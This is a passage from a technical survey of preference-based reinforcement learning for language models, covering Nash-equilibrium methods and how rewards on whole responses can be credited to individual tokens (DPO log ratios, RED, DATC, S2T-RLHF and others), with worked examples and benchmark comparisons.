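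In another test, the judge preferred trajectories with a high total reward but a low reward in the last quarter of the episode. SPO learned this consistently, while the reward-based learner often struggled because its reward model scored each step from only the current state and action, which can't express such a rule. The test shows an advantage for SPO over this type of reward model, but not over every possible reward.

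### Ending with one policy instead of an average

SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all its policies, and the latest one may be poor. When the learner favors A, C has the highest win rate against it, so the learner shifts toward C, then toward B, and then back to A. The average can approach the von Neumann winner while the current policy keeps cycling. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that using the average for language models would take too much memory and time, because every past model would have to be stored and run.

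*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues) avoids the average by penalizing each player for moving away from a reference model. The payoff becomes

P(π preferred to π′) − β·KL(π, π_ref) + β·KL(π′, π_ref),

where KL measures how far a policy is from the reference π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(w/β), where w is its win rate against the equilibrium policy.

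The penalty also changes the equilibrium. The table shows it for the A–B–C example, with a reference model that chooses each option equally often.

| β | A | B | C | Strongest opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 16% | 49% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 20% | 37% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 56.4% |

With a penalty, a fixed reward equal to each response's win rate against the equilibrium policy can single out that policy. Ordinary training on this reward with the same penalty would produce the equilibrium policy, but the learner would have to know that policy already to calculate the reward.

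Munos and colleagues first train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, then trains the language model against an opponent partway between the current model and the reference. Nash-MD builds this opponent by averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, so if the current model chooses between two responses 90–10 and the reference 50–50, the halfway opponent chooses 75–25. They prove that the latest policy converges to the penalized equilibrium when the policy is a table of probabilities. They tested versions for neural networks on summarizing posts, with another language model as the judge, so the test doesn't directly measure what people prefer.

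*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a variant whose opponent can be set anywhere from the current model to the model that produced the original data. Playing against the current model should make the result depend less on that data, but staying closer to the data may also help.

Other work tries to make convergence faster or more stable. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) shows that the penalty isn't always necessary. It proves that with an optimistic update, which anticipates how win rates are changing, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step after an initial period. The authors believe their bounds on that period and on the rate are loose. EGPO aims to keep the fast convergence when the updates are noisy, up to an error that grows with the noise.

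*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. It proves that the latest policy converges under simple self-play, but finds that the updates may become unstable. Its remedy, Nash Prox, embeds self-play in a series of easier games that keep the policy close to a recent version of itself. It also applies the method to language models.

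Most of these results are about solving the game, not how many human answers it takes to learn the preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Ye and coauthors that does study how many answers are needed. Munos and colleagues treat the preference model as known, while Ye and coauthors let the learner estimate it from a finite class of candidates, using either new or recorded comparisons.

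Recorded comparisons must also cover more behavior when there is no reward. Suppose the records show that A usually beats B but contain nothing about C. A learner with a reward model can still aim to match the best policy that the records cover, but a learner looking for the von Neumann winner can't tell whether C beats A. *REBEL* (2024) cites proofs from game theory that covering one good policy isn't enough, so it assumes that the data cover that policy's matchups with all the others. It conjectures that allowing general preferences requires this broader coverage.

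### Comparing whole conversations

In a conversation, an early reply may look poor but lead to a better result. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) therefore compares finished conversations. Its algorithm, MTPO, values each reply by how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred to one from the current model, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The same update works with a fitted reward, which stays fixed during training, whereas MTPO's target changes as the model changes.

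A conversation's final state contains the whole conversation, so the final-state reduction from Wang and colleagues applies in principle. But the bound for finitely many states isn't useful here because there are far too many possible conversations.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) uses an optimistic update, OMPO, for the same kind of problem. On a small problem with exactly computable values, OMPO approached equilibrium faster than the alternative. The paper also tests OMPO on MT-bench-101, a collection of multi-turn conversations, with PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, as the judge. For two baseline methods, it samples five complete conversations from each starting point and estimates how often each conversation beats the others. PairRM can also compare unfinished conversations, so it can provide feedback on individual turns, unlike a person who compares only finished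 conversations.

### What a high win rate guarantees

When a true reward exists, a small duality gap doesn't always mean that the learner loses little reward. It does when a Bradley–Terry judge compares two policies that each give one fixed response. If the better policy wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.1, its reward is higher by only about 0.2.

A random policy with the same gap can be much worse because, as in the earlier example of the gamble, win rates don't reflect how large a rare loss is. If a policy produces the best response 90% of the time and otherwise makes an error that lowers the reward by 100, the best response beats it only about 55% of the time, but the policy's average loss is 10.

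## Which token rewards a preference between whole responses determines

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but people usually compare finished responses. Developers who want to know how much each token contributed have to infer it from those comparisons. The comparisons can determine the best way of writing responses even if they don't determine each token's reward.

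### Text generation as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action appends the next token. A finished response is a trajectory, and its total reward is the sum of its token rewards. A Bradley–Terry judge compares responses by these totals.

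Transitions are deterministic, which removes some difficulties. A response's score depends only on what the model wrote, so nothing like the courier's ferry can make a good choice look bad. The learner also knows the transitions from the start. Q-values, the expected total reward from each action onward, again determine every action's exact reward. Skalse and colleagues show that with random transitions, Q-values determine only an action's average reward over the possible next states.

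The difficulty that Jia and colleagues point out remains. Each state contains its whole history, so covering state–action pairs is as hard as covering trajectories. A courier can reach the same door by two routes, but two responses that differ in one early word never reach the same state again, even if every later word is identical. If a target model makes each token of some response 10% more likely than the data model does, a 100-token response is about 13,800 times as likely under the target model, and a 1,000-token response is more than 10⁴¹ times as likely. The change-of-measure lemma used for recorded trajectories can't help here, because it relies on many routes leading into the same state.

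Assuming that the score is a sum over tokens doesn't help either, because any scoring of whole responses can be written as such a sum by assigning the entire score to the last token. In the earlier examples, a learner could solve for step rewards because the same steps recurred in different trajectories. But a new response always ends in a state–action pair that the learner hasn't seen, so the learner can't predict its score from old ones without assuming that similar texts earn similar rewards.

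### How DPO assigns a number to each token

The original derivation of DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons, treated a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues later derived it with each token as a separate action.

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected reward, minus penalties, that any model can achieve from state s onward. The derivation has four steps:

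1. The best policy multiplies each token's reference probability by an exponential of how much the token improves the prospects. If s′ is the text after adding token a, then π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s))/β).
2. Taking logarithms gives β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).
3. Adding this up over a response cancels all the intermediate values. What remains is the response's total reward minus V\*(prompt).
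4. Two responses to the same prompt share V\*(prompt), so the difference between their sums is exactly the difference in reward. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts preferences from the two models' token probabilities alone.

DPO adjusts the model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Researchers call the trained model's β log(π/π_ref) its implicit token reward. Step 2 shows that, at the optimum, this is the original reward after potential-based shaping, with V\* as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log ratios of this form can reproduce the preferences that any token reward generates.

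### Three tokens and many possible rewards

Suppose the prompt is "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" The model answers with "in," then "July" or "June," then "1969" or "1970." The judge's hidden score is 2 for "in July 1969" and 0 for the other three responses. The reference model picks the month and the year by coin toss, and β = 1. The table shows three token rewards that fit this judge.

| Token | Everything on the last token | Credit for the month | DPO log ratio |
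|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "July" | 0 | 2 | 0.48 |
| "June" | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| "1969" after "in July" | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| "1970" after "in July" | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |
| Either year after "in June" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "in July 1969" | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Total for any other response | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

In every column, the correct answer's total is 2 higher than any other answer's, so the judge prefers it 88% of the time. The best policy is also the same in every column and gives the correct answer 71% of the time. But the columns differ in whether the month or the year gets the credit.

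This small problem has seven token rewards, since each year has a separate reward after each month. Comparisons determine only the three independent differences among the four totals. That leaves four free numbers: a potential for each of the unfinished texts "in," "in July" and "in June," plus a constant. In longer responses, each additional unfinished text adds another free number.

The DPO column is a convenient convention because it is unique once the reference model and β are fixed, but there is no special reason to consider it the true reward. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) adopts it as a convention and acknowledges that shaping makes the token reward non-unique. The column's values also depend on the reference model. If the reference model wrote "July" 90% of the time, the log ratio for "July" would fall from 0.48 to 0.08, even with the same judge.

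The choice of column starts to matter when a method weights tokens unequally. Doubling the weight of the last token leaves the three wrong answers tied at 0 in the first column, but in the second it lowers "in July 1970" to −2, below both answers with "June." Zhao and colleagues face a version of this problem. They vary the penalty strength from token to token, so terms that cancel in DPO no longer cancel, and they describe their objective as an approximation.

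Log ratios can still show which words are wrong. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. Their trained model gave visibly lower log ratios to the wrong words, which they present as qualitative evidence from a few examples. Comparisons of whole summaries don't guarantee this pattern, because it depends on how the network generalizes from similar mistakes elsewhere. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that implicit rewards rely heavily on the specific tokens in the training responses.

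### Reward, value and advantage

A token's reward is what it earns immediately. The value of an unfinished text is the average total reward still to come if a particular policy writes the rest. A token's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the text before it, which is how much choosing that token changes the expected total reward.

Values and advantages depend on which model finishes the text. The values below use the first column's reward without the penalty. If the coin-tossing reference model finishes the answer, "in" has a value of 0.5 and "in July" has a value of 1, so "July" has an advantage of 0.5 and "1969" has an advantage of 1. If the answer is finished by a model that still tosses a coin for the month but always gets the year right, "in" has a value of 1 and "in July" has a value of 2, so "July" has an advantage of 1 and "1969" has an advantage of 0.

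This distinction also affects reward models, the networks that developers train to score responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, notes that standard training uses only the score at the last token, so nothing determines the scores before it. Ordinary reward models of various sizes picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time when they scored only the first half of each response. Nikulkov added penalties that pull each intermediate score toward the next score and the final one. For the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and accuracy on full responses stayed about the same.

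The preference labels were the same as before, so the improvement came from requiring intermediate scores to predict the final one. The new scores are approximate values, based on the assumption that whoever wrote the training responses will finish the text. Nikulkov acknowledges that they don't measure the intrinsic quality of an unfinished response.

### Why advantages work as rewards and Q-values may not

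Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ can replace the rewards without changing which policy is best. The sum of μ's advantages, averaged over trajectories from a policy π, equals π's value minus μ's value. Since μ's value is fixed, maximizing this average also maximizes the original reward. When transitions are deterministic, this is reward shaping again, with μ's value function as the potential.

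They also show that Q-values can fail. In their example, the first action leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The two actions in b earn 1 and 0, and those in c earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes to b but would take the worse action in either state. The table adds up μ's Q-values and advantages along the best route through each state.

| Route, taking the better last action | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
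|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that uses Q-values as rewards goes through c and loses 1/3, because each Q-value already includes the reward expected later, and adding Q-values counts that reward more than once. In text, this can favor padding a response with filler. Suppose an unfinished solution has an 80% chance of ending in a correct answer worth 1. A filler word that leaves this chance unchanged has a Q-value of 0.8 and an advantage of 0, so ten such words would add 8 to the sum of Q-values. Q-values rank the possible next tokens in the same order as advantages, so the error comes only from adding them up along the response.

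In practice, the learner has to estimate the advantages. If the root-mean-square error of these estimates is δ, the resulting policy loses at most 2H√C·δ, plus any loss from imperfect optimization. C measures how well the data used for the estimates cover every possible policy. For text, C grows exponentially with length, so the guarantee is weak unless the learner can generalize between similar texts.

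### What would determine the token rewards

One option is to restrict the possible rewards. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes that each token's reward is linear in d known features, with separate weights for each position. Its regret bound then grows as dH^1.5·√K over K rounds.

Suppose the judge in the Apollo example instead gives one point for the right month and one for the right year, and a token's reward can't depend on the text before it. The totals then determine that "July" earns 1 more than "June" and "1969" earns 1 more than "1970." They don't determine the individual rewards, because adding a constant to both months and subtracting it from both years leaves every total unchanged. Rewards that ignore earlier text also can't represent the original judge, who gives credit only for a fully correct date, so a convenient restriction may exclude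 the true reward.

*TokenRatio* (2026) assumes a Bradley–Terry model for individual tokens and fits it to comparisons of whole responses. Some added assumption is needed because, as *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) explains, the usual response-level model doesn't cover preferences between partial responses.

Researchers can also collect new data by stopping a response partway, having a model finish it several times and scoring the results. These scores can be used to estimate values and advantages for the model that writes the continuations. With four continuations and an even chance of success, the estimated value has a standard error of 0.25. The scores don't show how the original reward was divided among tokens, but training doesn't need that.

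Comparing two complete continuations of the same text adds no new kind of information, because these are whole responses with a shared beginning. To distinguish the first two columns of the Apollo table, a judge would have to compare pieces from different contexts by the reward each piece earns on its own. For example, a Bradley–Terry judge comparing "1969" after "in July" with "1970" after "in June" would choose "1969" 88% of the time under the first column and 50% under the second. Skalse and colleagues' result on pieces of any length implies that enough comparisons like this would determine every token reward. But a person might be unable to make them if only the complete date matters to them.

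### Whether a non-unique token reward can speed up learning

Dividing a known score among tokens adds no information about what the judge prefers, but it can make training less noisy. Suppose the coin-tossing model is learning which month to write. If training credits the month with the whole response's score, "July" gets 2 or 0 depending on the year. The model needs about four responses with "July" before their average exceeds the score for "June" by two standard errors. With exact advantages, "July" always gets 0.5 and "June" always gets −0.5, so one response with each month is enough.

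This works only if the model credits each token with its own advantage alone. Adding the advantages of later tokens, as reinforcement learning algorithms normally do with rewards, would bring back the noise from the year. Leaving them out causes no bias if the advantages are those of the model in training, because its later advantages average zero. Another policy's advantages don't necessarily average zero, but *Rewarding Progress* (2024) still recommends taking advantages from a separate "prover" policy to improve exploration. In a toy task with exact advantages, its learner reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations.

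Rewards for intermediate steps can help much more when they contain new information. *h1* (2025) analyzes a reward that the learner receives after each step as long as every step so far is right. If a model guesses at random in the 20-step all-success problem, a reward given only at the end multiplies the signal about the first step by roughly two millionths. With step rewards, the corresponding factor in the paper's formula is about two thirds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also proposes partial credit for targets that a model almost never produces, such as a score for how few edits separate its text from the target.

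Estimating token credit can also take more computation than it saves. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained a small language model on math problems with known answers. One version gave every token in a response the same credit. Another sampled four continuations from each of five positions in the response and credited each segment with the change in estimated value. After equal numbers of updates, the second version was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. But the continuations took up 91% of its generated tokens, so when both versions generated the same number of tokens, it completed 50 updates instead of 584 and was 14.3 points less accurate. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points less accurate.

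Singh and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of token credit push training in a useful direction. They isolated the part of each update that no reweighting of whole responses could produce, and compared it with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, credit from sampled continuations scored 0.84, and the log ratio between the current model and its reference scored −0.01. The log ratio's low score is plausible because it measures how the model has already changed, and it equals an advantage for the intended reward only once the model is optimal for that reward.

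## Methods that assign preference feedback to individual tokens

Sampling continuations of an unfinished response can show how much each token contributed, but it can use most of the training compute. Many researchers therefore estimate these contributions from models they already have, such as a reward model or a model trained with DPO.

The usual training algorithms barely distinguish between tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the default for training on human preferences, receives the reward model's score at the last token and zero reward at every earlier one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. It then rescales the difference and uses it as the advantage for every token in that response.

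Dividing the score among individual tokens can change the total score, and it can also change which policy is best.

### Log ratios from a preference-trained model

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use the DPO log ratio as a token reward. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), has four steps:

1. Train a model π_dpo on recorded comparisons with DPO.
2. Let the current model π write responses to a batch of prompts.
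3. Give each token the reward β₁ log(π_dpo/π_ref) − β₂ log(π/π_ref). The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. At the last token, add a separate reward model's score for the whole response.
4. Update π with PPO and return to step 2.

The DPO terms add up to the reward that DPO implies for the response, not to the separate score. RTO therefore optimizes a mixture of two rewards, and its best policy generally differs from the best policy under either one.

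Without the separate score, RTO would add little to DPO. If β₁ = β₂ = β, the token reward becomes β log(π_dpo/π), and the policy that maximizes its average is π_dpo. Other values of β₁ and β₂ lead to the policy that DPO would give with a stronger or weaker penalty. If RTO does better than DPO, the reason must therefore be the added score, the changed penalty or the path that training takes.

In their 2024 experiments, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against a baseline model's, RTO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, reached 25.5% without assigning token credit. RTO led SimPO by more on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, 20.3% to 14.5% after adjusting for style.

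The paper also proves that token rewards can make the best response exponentially easier to find. With two possible tokens at each of 20 positions, a learner that sees only response scores may have to try about a million responses. If the best response has a probability of at least 1/4 under an ideal model, a learner whose token rewards are that model's log probabilities needs to try only eight. The theorem doesn't show that RTO gains the same advantage, because this second learner is given its token rewards, while RTO calculates them from comparisons of whole responses.

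DPO's loss gives every token's log ratio the same weight. Se-DPO, from Zhao and colleagues, instead multiplies each log ratio by a weight c_t, so a response's total becomes the sum of c_t·β log(π/π_ref). The paper shows that, to keep noise low, c_t should be proportional to the size of the token's true reward divided by the variance of its estimate. Neither quantity is known, so a small network calculates c_t from the size of the log ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position, and updates it throughout training.

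Se-DPO's weights can change a response's total log ratio, even though they average 1 in each response. Suppose four tokens have log ratios of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and weights of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The total rises from 2 to 5, as if β were 2.5 times as large. Se-DPO therefore changes how strongly the model's probabilities imply a preference, as well as how much each token counts. It isn't guaranteed to keep DPO's best policy.

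With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preferences from a reward model, Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 36.2% to 43.3%. Its responses were about 20% longer, but most of the AlpacaEval gain remained after adjusting for length. On MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, its score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a similar run with a different preference model, its weakest categories were reasoning, coding and math.

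Fixing the weights after the first 4% of training gave only 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weights must keep changing. But the log ratios are still close to zero that early in training, so the fixed weights were probably poor. Fixing the weights at their values from a finished run would have been a better test.

### Differences between the scores of successive prefixes

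A reward model can score an unfinished response as well as a finished one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, credit each token with the change in score when it is added:

credit for token t = R(text up to t) − R(text up to t − 1).

Suppose a reward model scores the Apollo prompt alone at 0, and scores it at 0.2 with "in" added, 1.1 with "in July" and 2 with "in July 1969". Each token's credit is the change in score when it is added, so the three credits are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If the last token were "1970" and the final score 0, that token's credit would be −1.1. The credits always add up to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone. This method is potential-based shaping with the prefix scores as the potential, so the best policy stays the same even if the prefix scores are meaningless.

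The same cancellation limits what RED can achieve. When a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the probability of "July," it normally adds up the credits from that token onward. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which is the final score minus the 0.2 for "in." Since the model had already written "in," subtracting 0.2 doesn't favor any choice of month. The subtraction can make the update less noisy if the prefix score predicts the final score well, and noisier if it doesn't. PPO usually replaces some of the later credits with its own value estimates, so RED can also affect how quickly those estimates become accurate.

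In 2024, Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on the Nectar question-answering dataset. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Model | PPO: wins / losses | PPO with RED: wins / losses | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% | +37 points |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% | +0.5 points |
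| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% | −1.5 points |

RED increased wins with all three models, but with the two newer models it increased losses by about as much. The reward model's scores rose in every case.

### Attention and gradients inside the reward model

A reward model's attention weights describe how much it draws on each token when it calculates a score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduces Attention Based Credit (ABC), which uses these weights to divide the score among the tokens. If the shares add up to 1, the credits add up to the score. *SCAR* (2025) argues that ABC preserves the best policy but that attention is only a rough guide to importance. It instead uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each piece of text with its marginal contribution to the score.

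Keeping every response's total the same does keep the best policy the same. But it doesn't guarantee that token-by-token updates move toward that policy. Suppose a response has two tokens and the model chooses only the second:

| Second token | Response score | Credit for first token | Credit for second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

X gives the better response, but an algorithm that counts only credits from the second token onward will favor Y. RED avoids this problem because a token's credit, unlike a share of the final score, never depends on the tokens after it.

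Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would change if a token were slightly different. Their method, DATC, builds on GRPO:

1. Score each response and calculate its GRPO advantage A.
2. Run one backward pass through the reward model to get the gradient at every token.
3. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how much better or worse each possible token b would be than the current model's average choice. Call this C(b).
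4. Calculate the predicted benefit of making the chosen token a more likely: d = p(a)C(a) − Σ p(b)²C(b), up to a scale factor, where p is the current model's probability.
5. Give larger weights to tokens where A·d is high, keeping the weights between 1/4 and 4 and their average at 1. Multiply the advantage by these weights.

Suppose there are two possible tokens and the chosen one is better by 2. If the model gives the chosen token a probability of 50%, d is 0.5. At 90%, d is only 0.036, because the model has little left to learn about this choice.

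DATC's token advantages average to the response's advantage, but they can still change which tokens training favors overall. Consider a token that appears equally often in responses with advantages of +1 and −1. Under GRPO, the two updates cancel. If the gradient favors the token, DATC might give it a weight of 4 in the good responses and 1/4 in the bad ones, so the combined update makes the token more likely. The gradient thus adds the reward model's estimate of tokens that the language model didn't write. If that estimate is wrong, training can move away from the best policy. Hu and colleagues prove only that, in a simplified model, a small DATC update has at least as large a predicted gain as a GRPO update.

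The base models were lightly fine-tuned, then trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives win rates, with the variation over three DATC runs.

| Model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 ± 0.5 |
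| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 ± 0.6 |

DATC took 6–9% more GPU time. The gains were large for the Qwen base model but within the variation between runs for the instruct version. In a blind test with the Qwen base model, seven people chose the best of four responses to each of 120 prompts. DATC won on 78 prompts, GRPO on 20, P2T (another gradient-based method) on 18, and RED on 4.

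RED also did much worse than plain GRPO on AlpacaEval, scoring 13.2% against GRPO's 37.4%, although it had improved PPO in its own paper. This may be because PPO learns a value estimate that can compensate for errors in the prefix scores, whereas GRPO has no such estimate. Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models score unfinished text inaccurately, so these errors could be large.

### Sentences first, then tokens

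People usually judge claims and sentences, not isolated tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy response score directly among tokens can therefore amplify the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences.

The method replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (a numerical summary of its meaning) change. It uses these changes to fit an influence vector for each sentence. A bargaining formula then turns the vectors into shares of the score. For example, if two sentences have unrelated vectors with lengths 2 and 1, the first sentence gets two thirds of the score and the second gets one third. A small network, trained along with the language model, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

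These credits add up to the response's score, but they all have the same sign, so a false sentence in a response with a positive score still gets positive credit. RED could give it negative credit. Chen and colleagues tested a version that multiplies PPO's advantage by limited token weights instead of using the exact shares, so the proof that the credits add up to the score doesn't strictly apply to it.

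The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, S2T-RLHF won 53.0% and lost 36.5% against ordinary PPO, won 51.5% and lost 38.0% against ABC, and won 48.1% and lost 43.1% against SCAR. The rest were ties. Each training step took 82% longer than with PPO, mainly because the reward model had to score all the sentence variants.

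| Method | What the credits add up to | Does it keep the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| RTO | DPO's implied reward, plus a separate score | No, it optimizes a mixture of rewards |
| Se-DPO | No fixed total; weights average 1 | No guarantee |
| RED | Response score minus prompt score | Yes |
| ABC | Response score | Yes in principle, but token updates can favor another policy |
| DATC | Token advantages average to the response's advantage | No guarantee |
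| S2T-RLHF | Response score, before the limits on weights | As for ABC before the limits; no guarantee after |

### Better credit, less noise or larger steps

A method may score higher on a benchmark only because its training updates were less noisy or effectively larger, so a higher score doesn't show that the method found the tokens that mattered.

The best evidence that better credit assignment helps is DATC's shuffling test. Hu and colleagues randomly rearranged the token weights within each response, which left their distribution unchanged. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%. DATC's advantage therefore depended on which tokens got the large weights, not just on having unequal weights. Using the gradient's size but not its direction cut the win rate to 1.5%.

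However, RED can help without accurate credit for each token. Li and colleagues added random amounts to the token credits and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the variation in the credits, RED did better than PPO with a single final reward. The added noise doesn't depend on which token the model chooses next, so it leaves the average update the same when the algorithm sums all later credits.

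S2T-RLHF also kept much of its advantage over PPO with uniform credit. The full method beat PPO by 53.3% to 38.3%, and in the same test a version with equal shares for all sentences won by 51.4% to 38.8%. With equal credit for all tokens in a sentence, it won by 48.5% to 39.1%. Training the token network in advance didn't make learning more stable, and Chen and colleagues attribute the method's stability to the limits on token weights rather than to what the network learned.

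The S2T-RLHF results also suggest that the effective step size matters. Late in training, the S2T-RLHF model had moved about 60% further from the reference model than the PPO model had, at the same learning rate. In the plotted runs, the four versions tested ranked in the same order for final reward as for distance from the reference. PPO might have earned more reward if it had moved as far. To separate the effect of the method from that of step size, researchers would have to tune the learning rate for each method and compare rewards at equal distances.

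The learning rate can also change which method looks better. In one run at about three times the main experiments' rate, training with ABC and SCAR collapsed, while S2T-RLHF continued to work. A method that looks better at one rate may just tolerate that rate better. DATC and GRPO also shared a learning rate, so the results don't show how well GRPO would do at its own best rate, but the shuffling test makes it unlikely that step size explains all of DATC's gain. For Se-DPO, β is a concern as well as the learning rate, because unequal weights can act like a larger β.

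### Whether the credit goes to the right tokens

A more direct test would check the credits assigned to tokens whose importance is already known. The papers mostly offer selected examples instead. In examples from Hu and colleagues, DATC gives a large weight to "accurately" in a response that corrects "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece," and to "Google" in a response that names that search engine without enough evidence.

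The evidence for DPO log ratios is weak. In Singh and colleagues' test on math problems, similar log ratios did not usefully guide training. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that log ratios can give punctuation and line breaks too much importance, but attribute this to early training. In their own small experiment, about half of the most important tokens changed between early and late training. This shows that the log ratios stabilize, but not that they identify the right tokens. Implicit rewards have also been found to depend heavily on the exact tokens in the training responses, which is another reason to doubt them on new text.

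Changing the data can make it easier to identify the tokens responsible for a preference. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, Jiang (2025) has a language model correct only the undesirable parts of a losing response, using the winning response as a guide. The corrected response becomes the preferred one in a new pair, and training puts more weight on the tokens that differ. If two responses differ only in that one says "1969" and the other "1970," the preference can be attributed to the year. Such pairs could also be used to test the other methods, since good credits should change most near the edited tokens.

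People can also mark the relevant text themselves. *SCAR* describes earlier work in which training on annotators' feedback about individual spans gave better results than training on one reward for the whole response. Unlike the methods that divide a score, span feedback adds new information about what people prefer.

### The gains that theory would predict

With real per-step rewards, a learner can need fewer trajectories by a factor of H, the number of steps in each trajectory, or exponentially fewer in the hardest problems. But methods that calculate token credits from existing comparisons collect no new judgments, so they should reduce the number of generated responses needed rather than the number of human labels.

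In an ideal case, where a response's score is the sum of 500 independent token contributions of equal size, exact credit for each token would reduce the number of responses needed by a factor of about 500. Zhong and colleagues report that RTO matched PPO with an eighth of the data, a much smaller reduction, and part of it may come from RTO's second reward. The other papers mostly report benchmark scores after a fixed amount of training, which can't be converted into a reduction in the number of responses needed.

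The ideal case also assumes that each token contributes separately, which isn't true of the month and the year in the Apollo example. DATC's gain comes instead from gradients that estimate the effect of tokens the model never wrote. Per-step rewards for the tokens it did write wouldn't provide that information.
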